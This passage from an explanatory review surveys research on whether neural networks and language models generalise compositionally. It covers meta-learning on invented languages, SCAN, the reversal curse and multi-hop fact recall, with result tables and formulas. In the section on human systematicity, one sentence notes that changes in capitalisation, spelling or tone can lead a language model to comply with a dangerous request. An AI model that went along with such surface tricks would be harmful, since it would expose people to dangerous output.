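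In the next episode "gar" may mean red or be a function word, so storing its meaning in the weights doesn't help. Over 100,000 episodes, the network can lower its loss only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples it has just received. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network has to handle each new language from the examples alone.

Lake and Baroni gave networks and 25 people the same test, which had 14 examples and ten queries. The examples stayed visible to the people throughout. They also tested GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest language model at the time.

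| Who or what took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Best meta-trained network, taking its most probable answer | 100% |
| The same network, drawing answers at random by their probability | 82.4% |
| Average of ten meta-trained networks, most probable answer | 92.9% |
| Same type of network, trained only on the 14 examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, best of several set-ups | 58.0% |

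People and the network made some of the same mistakes. Both sometimes gave exactly one colour per word, as if "sen" and "vok" were colour words too. This mistake accounted for 24% of the people's errors and 56% of the network's. The resemblance is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni replaced about a fifth of the correct answers in training with errors of the kinds people make, a proportion chosen to match the people's accuracy.

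The method also reduced the error rate on "add jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made new episodes by shuffling the meanings of the verbs and directions, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. From these episodes the network can learn that any verb can appear wherever another can, which the original data left open. As with the convolutional network that learned to copy, the designers supplied the generalisation, but this time they used a standard architecture and supplied it through the data.

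In another version of SCAN, the test requires longer action sequences than any in training, and the meta-trained network got every item wrong. Lake and Baroni say that the method does not extend to kinds of episode the network was not trained on, but they still claim to have successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

### How new were the new languages?

Two teams re-examined this claim in 2026. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues trained the network from scratch. It scored 95.2% on 2,000 queries from 200 validation languages, almost the same as Lake and Baroni's benchmark score. The team then compared those languages with the ones used in training. In 178 of the 200, the three function words followed a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in training with other words and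 colours. Only one language contained a new rule form. The score therefore mostly shows that the network can put new words into familiar structures.

Accuracy also fell as queries got longer, from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries, the longest in training. On nine-word queries it was 16.3%, even though the correct outputs were no longer than those in training.

A system that applied the rules and occasionally slipped would also do worse on long queries, so what matters is how steeply accuracy falls. If every word carried the same independent chance of a slip, a score of 98.4% on two words would imply

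0.984^(8/2) ≈ 94% on eight words, and 0.984^(9/2) ≈ 93% on nine.

Longer queries also tend to be more complicated, which may explain part of the decline in accuracy up to eight words. But it can hardly explain why one more word then cuts accuracy by three quarters, exactly where the training data end.

Willkomm and colleagues also found that the network could fail even when all the lengths and rules were familiar. They gave it languages with a function f, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and a function g, which keeps it. The examples showed f and g together in both orders and determined how to bracket longer queries. In languages where f took precedence, the network failed every query with f, g and f in a row. But when the team asked for the inner part of the query alone, and separately for the outer step with the inner result filled in, the network got both right 98.8% of the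 time.

About 80% of the network's wrong answers were the correct output for f, f and f, a query of the same length that it always answered correctly. This is the sort of error we would expect if the network were extrapolating from patterns. Missing knowledge of either function can't explain it, since the network could do each step by itself.

In another comparison, the network handled new combinations of familiar features much better than changes to something that had been constant throughout training. It scored 95% on test rules that paired features which had each occurred in training but never together, about the same as on comparable familiar rules. Accuracy was only between 13% and 45% on rules that changed a constant, for instance by putting a function word in an unfamiliar position or giving it three arguments, although the examples demonstrated these rules just as often. Colour words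 had always meant one colour in training. When the examples together implied that a word stood for two colours, the network reproduced every example correctly but still gave a single colour when asked about the word alone.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one of Lake and Baroni's networks, a version trained on correct answers without the human errors. They kept the language and examples from the human experiment and changed only the query. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. On one query they studied closely, it was right 62% of the time when green was the colour missing from the combined examples, and 16% of the time when it was yellow. The rules of these languages treat all colours alike, so a system that applied them should not do worse with yellow.

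They then altered the language slightly, replacing "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn to repeat something two to eight times, though less reliably as the number grew, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times or to give it just once. Function words in training had always produced between two and eight colours, so Lake and Baroni would expect it to fail at nine. The failure of a new network is harder to excuse. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained it without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, despite its practice with shorter and longer rules.

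Neither team tested people on its new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas are surely right that people would cope with four repetitions, but nobody knows how well they would do on three functions in a row. The networks were also tiny, with about 1.4 million weights, and were trained only on these invented languages. The results refute the claim that this training gives a network a general ability to apply a rule learned from examples, but they don't show what larger networks learn from richer data.

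SCAN and the invented languages may also leave out part of what makes combination difficult, because their commands already specify which operations to carry out. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, gave transformers two grids of digits and asked for a sequence of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that would turn one grid into the other. The moves can cancel or hide each other's effects. Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles but only 55.3% of a set designed to have more of these interactions, and the gap remained even when the solutions didn't exceed the length of those in training. It almost disappeared when they gave the network every move except the last. A good score on a test like SCAN is therefore a poor guide to tasks where the model has to find the right combination itself. But puzzles whose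 moves interact in this way may be harder for any solver, so this drop is weaker evidence of pattern extrapolation than the one-sided errors with f and g.

### Are people any more systematic?

By contrast, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks now show compositional abilities comparable to people's when researchers hold both to the same empirical standards. Lake also developed SCAN and the meta-learning method.

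Most of their evidence comes from large language models. A person who chats with one does not get the impression that it understands "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". These models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Even for GPT-2, a small early model, about 67% of the generated sentences had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence.

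They also point out that people fall short of the ideal. Both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when their knowledge of the world interferes. Few readers can make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it only repeats a construction that is easy when it occurs once. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland used this example against the symbolic theory in the 1980s.

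Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute such difficulties to performance rather than competence, because people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. The same distinction could explain some of the networks' failures on long inputs, but it doesn't explain the failure with f, g and f, because the network succeeded with f, f and f.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about large models is anecdotal and that some gap remains. For example, changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to comply with a dangerous request, which looks more piecemeal than systematic. GPT-4's score on the invented language also fell from 58% to 14% when Lake and Baroni put the examples and queries in random order instead of sorting them by length, as they report in the supplement to their paper. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these figures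 are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a model in 2023 could converse fluently and still perform poorly on a small unfamiliar language.

### What would explain it?

If a future network answered every one of these queries correctly, whatever the length, colour or order of the functions, that would settle the dispute about its behaviour. It would not explain why, as Fodor and Pylyshyn asked, there are no minds that understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas complain that Lake and Baroni never say how their training would guarantee systematicity, or what explains it when it appears. This is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, but researchers can find out whether a particular model extends patterns or applies a rule without first explaining why all minds are systematic.

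Griffiths and colleagues propose an explanation based on the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. A computational-level description specifies the problem a system has to solve, and an algorithmic-level one specifies the representations and processes that solve it. In their view, grammar and logic are computational-level descriptions of the problems people face in using language and reasoning, while neural networks offer an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate a solution.

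Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept some of this, since they themselves suggested that networks might show how a brain implements a symbolic mind. The remaining disagreement is over whether thoughts have symbols as their parts. On the levels account, they don't have to. People and language models both learn from material that symbolic systems have produced, such as sentences, mathematics and computer programs, and this could make them roughly systematic even if their thoughts aren't made of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn instead explain systematicity by how a mind is built.

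Learners with little or piecemeal experience should have gaps in what they understand if systematicity comes from the material, but not if it comes from the architecture. The evidence from children is mixed so far. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite work by Steven Pinker which found that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. Lake and Baroni cite later studies which suggest that the ability to compose functions changes in important ways between infancy and preschool age, possibly because of learning.

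## When does training produce a rule that combines?

When researchers train a network from scratch on data they made themselves, they know exactly which combinations it has seen. In such studies, similar networks have scored close to 100% on new combinations in one experiment and close to 0% in another. Much of this difference comes from the training data, which limit what any learner could infer.

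### What substitution can reach

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching precisely enough to calculate in advance which new inputs it can solve. They imagine a learner that treats two fragments of an input as interchangeable if they are functionally k-equivalent, meaning that both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and give the same result in every context they share. An input is within the coverage of the data if one or more swaps of equivalent fragments turn it into a training example.

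A small task with two lookups shows how this works. A first table turns a pair of letters into a hidden state, and a second turns the state and a digit into the answer. Both tables are random. The learner sees the letters, the digit and the answer, but never the tables or the state. These are its training examples, with a dash for each input it has not seen:

| Letters | with 1 | with 2 | with 3 | with 4 |
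|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | p | q | r | – |
| CD | p | q | – | – |
| EF | s | q | – | t |
| GH | – | q | – | – |

When k = 2, AB and CD are equivalent because they give the same answers with 1 and with 2. The learner can therefore solve CD3 by replacing CD with AB, which gives r. This is the only unseen input it can solve. It can't use AB3 to solve EF3, because AB and EF give different answers with 1. It can't solve CD4 either, because nothing equivalent to CD has appeared with 4. GH shares only one context with each of the others, which is too few when k = 2. If k were 1, GH would be equivalent to both AB and EF, which contradict each other, so agreement in one context may be a coincidence.

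The right extra example can make several inputs solvable. If the data also contained GH1 with the answer p, GH would match AB in two contexts, and the learner could solve GH3. Adding AB4 as well would let it solve both CD4 and GH4. Repeating AB1 a thousand times would not make any more inputs solvable.

A rough count shows how much data full coverage needs. With n symbols there are n³ possible inputs. Suppose the training data contain a share p of them, or N = pn³ examples. About n pairs of letters lead to each hidden state. Any two of these pairs share about np² contexts in the data, and while that number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k. For chains of swaps to connect all n pairs, each must be equivalent to at least one other, so n × (np²)^k has to be about 1. Solving for p gives

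N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

Chang and colleagues proved that this exponent is correct up to logarithmic factors. A learner with more data than this can solve every new combination of table entries that have each occurred in training, but if it has less data and k is at least 2, it cannot do so on some tasks.

The predicted exponent is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang and colleagues measured 2.26 in GPT-2 networks trained from scratch. Enlarging the network about twentyfold, to 1.5 billion weights, did not change the exponent, and the exponent for Mamba, a different architecture, was also within the predicted range. With 50 symbols, 5,000 examples already covered every such combination in the test at k = 1, but the networks needed about 20,000 to get them all right. On inputs outside the coverage, their accuracy stayed at chance however long they trained.

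That last result shouldn't count against the networks, because each entry in a random table is independent of the others and no rule can predict a missing one. Real tasks have regularities that these tables lack, such as an operation that gives the same result whichever order its inputs come in, or one that occurs in both steps. Coverage therefore limits only this one way of generalising.

Another of their results is better evidence of pattern extrapolation. In a variant of the task, the second lookup also uses the second letter, so AB and CD are no longer interchangeable even if they lead to the same state. A system that looked up each step in turn would need only a larger second table. But the networks did not reach full accuracy in the usual training time, even when trained on about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations. Training them to write out the hidden state first helped but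 did not fully solve the problem.

### Two operations leave the rule open

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reported a more severe failure. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, has two main operations on strings of letters, labelled R and S here. R (rotate) moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and S (shift) moves the first letter to the end of the string. The networks produced a chain of thought (intermediate steps written before the answer), so they had to write down the result of the first operation before applying the second.

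The networks applied two operations in sequence to a string of letters. R replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and S moves the first letter to the end. The networks scored 100% on combinations they had trained on, but after training on R then R, R then S, and S then R, they scored 0.01% on S then S. For the string ABCD, the correct steps would be BCDA and then CDAB. The networks got the first step right every time and the second almost never. According to Zhao and colleagues, the networks follow the most similar combination from training. In this case that is S then R, so the second step turns BCDA into OPQN.

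In another test, the networks trained only on R then S and had to do S then R. In every case they wrote the wrong intermediate step but gave the right final answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

These errors fit pattern extrapolation very well. But whenever S came first in the training data, R came second, so the examples fit "carry out the two named operations in order" and "after S, always do R" equally well. Two operations and three combinations give a learner almost no evidence for inferring how to compose operations in general. The network trained on "jump" only by itself was in the same position. In some of the other tests, the required operation had never occurred in training, so no learner could have known what it did.

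The networks quickly learned the new combination when Zhao and colleagues trained them further with about 0.015% of the unseen cases included. For strings of four letters, of which there are 456,976, that is about 70 examples, far too few to teach the answers one by one. The networks had already learned to carry out S as a second step from R then S, and probably had to learn only when to do it.

### Six functions are enough, if the steps are written out

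*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with more operations to combine. The study used six functions, each of which replaces every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table, and applied them in sequences of two to six. Small transformers were trained on 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested on the rest. Those trained to write every intermediate result were almost perfect on the new sequences, while those trained to write only the final output scored zero.

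Zhao and colleagues had also trained their networks to write the intermediate step, and on a similar share of the possible combinations, three out of four. The results most likely differ because six functions in random sequences each appear in every position and next to many different neighbours, so a rule like "after S, always do R" no longer fits the data. The studies differ in other ways too, so this comparison supports that explanation but doesn't prove it.

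Pruthi and colleagues tested the explanation directly by varying what they call module coverage. One of their measures compares how often each function occupies a given position in training and in the test:

shift at one position = the sum over all functions of (share in test) × ln(share in test / share in training)

The researchers average this over the positions. In the test of S then S, the function S always fills both positions, but it filled each of them in only a third of the training combinations, if these were equally common. The shift is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1. For a random split of many sequences, it is close to zero. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers increased the shift, even for networks that wrote out their steps.

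The study also explains why earlier experiments disagreed about networks that give only the final answer. Two different sequences can compute the same function, as R then S and S then R do, so a network trained on one can answer the other without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues looked for such equivalences among more ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or picking out the vowels. The networks scored 70% when every test sequence had at least a weak equivalent in training, and 4% when none did.

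Researchers can easily miss these equivalences when they build a benchmark. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, the model still scored 84% on the test meant to contain no equivalents, because many partial equivalents remained. Equivalents also helped Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model, predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the extra training included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly when it did not.

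### Variety matters more than volume

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of network, could learn to combine modules if it was trained on enough different tasks. Each module was a set of weights for a small network. To make a task, they selected a few modules, added up their weights in given proportions, and applied the resulting small network to some numbers. The perceptron was given the numbers and a description of the task, and had to produce the output. With 16 modules and three in each task, there are 560 possible selections, and the proportions can vary within each one.

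Networks did better on new combinations when they were larger or trained on more tasks. In one comparison, the networks' outputs explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the task description listed the modules, scrambled them or only gave examples. The number of training tasks needed for this grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can perform all such tasks with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules. The capacity needed to memorise every task separately grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. If training favours simple solutions, it should therefore be more likely to find the general one as the family of tasks grows. However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the team could not prove that ordinary training will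 find them.

The networks did worse when the training tasks left out a module or when the modules fell into groups that never mixed, and adding more tasks of this kind did not help. In the second case, different sets of modules can produce the same training data, so no learner could tell which set is correct. Accuracy also fell when a few modules were rarely used, but not when a few were very common.

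A similar dispute concerns transformers and grammar. COGS is a set of artificial English sentences that a network learns to translate into logical formulas. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Transformers did badly, and several researchers blamed the architecture. Others replied that the test was unfair. Geiger and colleagues had proposed that training data are fair only if a learner that memorises what each function does with each kind of argument could solve the test. That learner would fail here because it would never have seen such a phrase as a subject.

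Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, reject both positions. COGS contains many nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase, so a network gets a lot of evidence that nouns are interchangeable and little that noun phrases are. Adding other kinds of noun phrase to the data made transformers better at the prepositional phrases too. Moisio and colleagues also generated more than a hundred versions of SCAN, the test with "jump", and found that this variety helped equally with new words and new structures. The architecture therefore did not cause most of the gap between the two. The fairness standard also looks too strict, since the networks could learn from neighbouring structures in a way the memorising learner could not.

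In experiments with images, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separately varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations. They also found that more varied data improved generalisation to new combinations, but more data alone did not.

### Tasks that some learners cannot solve

For some learners, no choice of training combinations is enough to produce a rule that combines. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analysed kernel models in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* These models represent their inputs in a fixed way and answer by adding up contributions from the training examples according to how similar each is to the new input. Very wide neural networks behave roughly like this under certain conditions. The theory assumes, in these models' favour, that the similarity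 of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that the answer to a new input is always a sum of values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that also occurred in training. If the input is a pair that never occurred in training, there is no value for the pair itself, and all that remains is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

This is fine if the task is to add two hidden numbers. It cannot work if the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same group. Let A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and let a positive answer mean "same group". If none of these four pairs occurred in training, the model needs

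f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0, but
f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

The two sums on the first line have the same total as the two on the second, and it cannot be both positive and negative, so the model must get at least one of the four wrong. Other training pairs may show that A goes with B and B with C, but the model cannot infer from this that A goes with C.

Even when a model could solve a task by adding a separate value for each input, training may not find that solution. In one addition task, the training data consist of every pair that includes a zero. The model learns part of each training answer as a value specific to that pair, and this part is missing when the pair is new. If the representation gives each single number a weight of 0.4 and the pair a weight of 0.2, the theory predicts that answers for new pairs will be two thirds (0.4/0.6) of the correct size,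 so the model would give about 2.7 for 3 + 1.

In another task, each input has two features and a context signal. The first feature gives the category in context 1, and the second gives it in context 2. The hardest version leaves out every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. A model that always answers "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2 is right on two thirds of the remaining data but wrong on every omitted case.

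Lippl and Stachenfeld built versions of these tasks from pictures and gave them to convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. In the hardest version, all three types scored below chance on the cases left out of training, so they had evidently learned the shortcut. They scored above chance when the training data left out fewer combinations. Their sums on new pairs were also too small, as the theory predicts. But the proof that some tasks are impossible covers only kernel models, so networks that change their representations during training may be able to solve those tasks.

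### Paying again for what the network already knows

If a network reused what it had learned, combining familiar steps should take less training than learning those steps did. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA networks, a common type of transformer, on four composite tasks together with their sub-tasks.

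In one task, the network must follow a chain through a list of short strings. With the list "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", it starts at "xy" and steps left to "ab". It then finds the other string that begins with "ab", which is "ab4fq", and outputs the string to its right, "wv7ql". The sub-tasks, such as copying a list forwards or backwards, train the network in each of these moves.

The network learned every sub-task, but it needed a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the sub-tasks together. It needed about as many when it had not trained on the sub-tasks, which suggests that it was hardly reusing them. The three other tasks, including multiplying long numbers, also took more examples than their sub-tasks combined. Thomm and colleagues also wrote a search program that received the sub-tasks as ready-made operations and only had to find the right arrangement.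 It learned the chain task from a single example. Being given the operations was a large advantage, but the result shows how little information was missing once they were available separately.

The training objective made more difference than the network's size. A network with 28 million weights learned the chain task from 300,000 examples when the researchers also trained its middle layers to predict intermediate results. An ordinary network with 150 million weights scored zero after training on the same number of examples.

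Together with the earlier experiments, this indicates that the difficulty lies mainly in the training. Transformers failed with two functions but succeeded with six, so their architecture can represent a general way of combining. But as with the even numbers, a narrow rule can fit every training example as well as a general one. In most of these studies, networks learned to combine only when the data were varied enough to exclude the narrow rules, or when the training also supplied the intermediate results. Architecture still made a difference in the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, where transformers needed fewer training tasks than the plain networks did.

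People could presumably manage S then S because they have carried out so many instructions before, although Zhao and colleagues did not test people. Large language models have read many instructions too, but when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on DataAlchemy, they saw similar declines on unfamiliar combinations. So experience with instructions in general did not stop these models from learning a narrow rule when the new examples allowed one. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which combinations occurred in training, so it is much harder to tell whether a success involved a new combination or a failure came from a gap in the data.

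## Can a model use a stored fact in ways it was not trained to?

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. If they train a model on the claim that the fictional Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they know exactly how the fact appeared in training and can then ask for it in a different way. Such experiments are therefore a very direct test of whether a model can use a stored fact in ways it was not trained to.

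### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. For 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. The team then asked about the first two groups in new wordings.

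| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse question, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

These figures are for the largest version of GPT-3. In the last column, the model read the fact in the prompt instead of training on it. When the name had come first in training, the description did not even make the right name more probable than a random one. Using other model sizes or a data set about ten times as large did not help.

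The likely cause is the training objective. A language model predicts a text piece by piece from left to right, so the loss on "A is B" is roughly

−ln P(A) − ln P(B given "A is")

Training lowers this loss by raising the two probabilities. The answer to "Who is B?" depends on P(A given "Who is B?"), which isn't in the formula. Bayes' rule doesn't connect the two directions, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different texts, and a model can give one a high probability and the other a low one without contradiction. An update could still change the network's representation of B as a side effect, making A more likely given B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen because the update depends only on predicting B from A. Marcus's copying network had a similar limitation, since what it learned about one digit did not carry over to another.

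In the even-numbers example, the training data left the rule open. That defence is weaker here, because ordinary text states many facts in both orders and the fine-tuning data added 30 more such facts. The model can also reverse a fact that appears in its prompt, but training it on a fact doesn't make that fact available for it to reverse.

Real facts show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. Of the Wikipedia facts it had stored, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. Large training sets probably state many of these facts both ways, so the smaller gap need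 not mean that newer models generalise better from one direction to the other.

In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it. However, the options include the missing name, so a model asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club could recall where each listed band started, which is the direction it learned.

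### Recalling a fact and comparing it with another

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which let them control all of the training. The biographies gave details such as birth date, university and main subject. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about others, whose biographies the networks had also seen.

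Even simple recall depended on how the biographies were written. The networks correctly answered 9.7% of direct questions when each person had one biography, and about 97% when each had five versions that varied in wording and sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether networks that recalled facts well could also use them. Some questions were about birth months, and others were about arbitrary scores from 0 to 99 that the researchers had assigned to 100 university subjects. They trained one group of networks only on direct answers, and another group also on examples that stated the relevant month or subject before the answer. The table gives the results after training on 50,000 people.

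| Question | Guessing | Direct answer, trained only on direct answers | Direct answer, trained on both kinds | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Whose subject has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

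The 95.3% in the first row is not very impressive, because a network that recalled the month and then applied a rule would only have to learn which of the twelve months are even-numbered. After training on 10,000 people, direct answers were still right only 76% of the time.

When the networks wrote the month first, nearly all their remaining errors came from recall. In the run with 10,000 people, the network wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it then always judged correctly, and guessed when the month was wrong, its accuracy would be

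0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%,

close to the 94.2% observed. So the network had both the fact and the rule, but it could not reliably apply one to the other without writing the fact down. Models can do some calculations silently when the prompt supplies the inputs. GPT-4, for example, could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum.

The networks could almost never search in reverse, from a person's details to their name. Even when given every detail of a biography, they could not supply the first name unless the training biographies had put some of the details before the name. GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

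### Two facts in one answer

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts in sequence. The performer is John Lennon, and Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. A model that answers immediately may have combined the facts, or it may have seen the song and Ono mentioned together in training.

To rule out the second possibility, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used 693 invented pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data included a question that required combining the two facts, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The four models tested, including GPT-4o, learned these facts and did well on new questions that combined them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better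 than chance when they didn't.

The order in which the facts are stored doesn't seem to explain the failure. An input passes through a transformer's layers only once, so the second fact must be stored in a later layer than the first. But if storage were random, about half the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%. Forcing the facts into the right layers also didn't help. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on the first fact produces a representation of Hay suited to output, while looking up the second fact needs one suited to input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this kind of mismatch in small networks and largely overcame it by running the input through the same layers twice.

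The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, although a model trained on both facts in one document can also learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. An experiment that combined an invented fact with a real one was more informative. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly on average. It knew nearly all the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined what it knew. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the people were fictional. Models can therefore combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step, but this one did so unreliably.

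Training a model on combined facts does not necessarily teach it to combine facts in general. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, gave each person in a similar set of biographies a friend and an enemy. Their small networks correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding two-step statements about some people to the training data raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 78%. Accuracy never exceeded 2% for people who appeared in no such statements. The networks had apparently learned more about particular people without learning a general way to combine facts.

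### How far frontier models have come

Much larger models have improved quickly at answering such questions without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested them on questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

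Greenblatt got the higher scores for Opus 4 and Gemini by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so they probably helped by letting the model do more computation. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

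Later in 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared two OpenAI models on 24 home-made questions. Four of the questions involve a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and each question takes one more step than the last to identify the capital.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
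|---|---|---|
| By its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Subramani's tentative explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses layers and so has several chances to look up a fact. This would fit what Zhang and colleagues found in small networks, but nobody has isolated the effect in Astra.

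The ability is still uneven. The best models tested in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle step was a country, but 5% when it was a year. A general procedure for looking up one fact and then another shouldn't depend so much on whether the middle step is a country or a year, although models may also store facts about countries more reliably.

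In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well leading open models combine facts from memory and facts stated in the prompt, with reasoning switched off. On questions whose separate facts each model knew, the models combined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, the models combined two of them every time.

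Stating facts in the prompt helps, but models still often fail to combine them. When Detkov and colleagues listed the links in a network of 50 to 60 points in the prompt, the models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights and tested them on a two-step question about three birth years stated in the prompt. They scored at best about 50%, where guessing would score 33%.

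### Reversed data, retrieval and written steps

The most direct remedy for the reversal curse is to train in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact in the reversed version. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Another method hides parts of a sentence and trains the model to fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), this method raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another.

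Neither figure shows that the models learned to reverse facts. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name, so that the model never had to predict it from the description, accuracy fell to 0%. The network's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were also about as far apart as those of unrelated facts. Training seems to have stored the reverse as a second entry. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a network design that overcomes the curse without reversed data, which suggests that the limitation comes from the usual way of training and not from neural networks in general.

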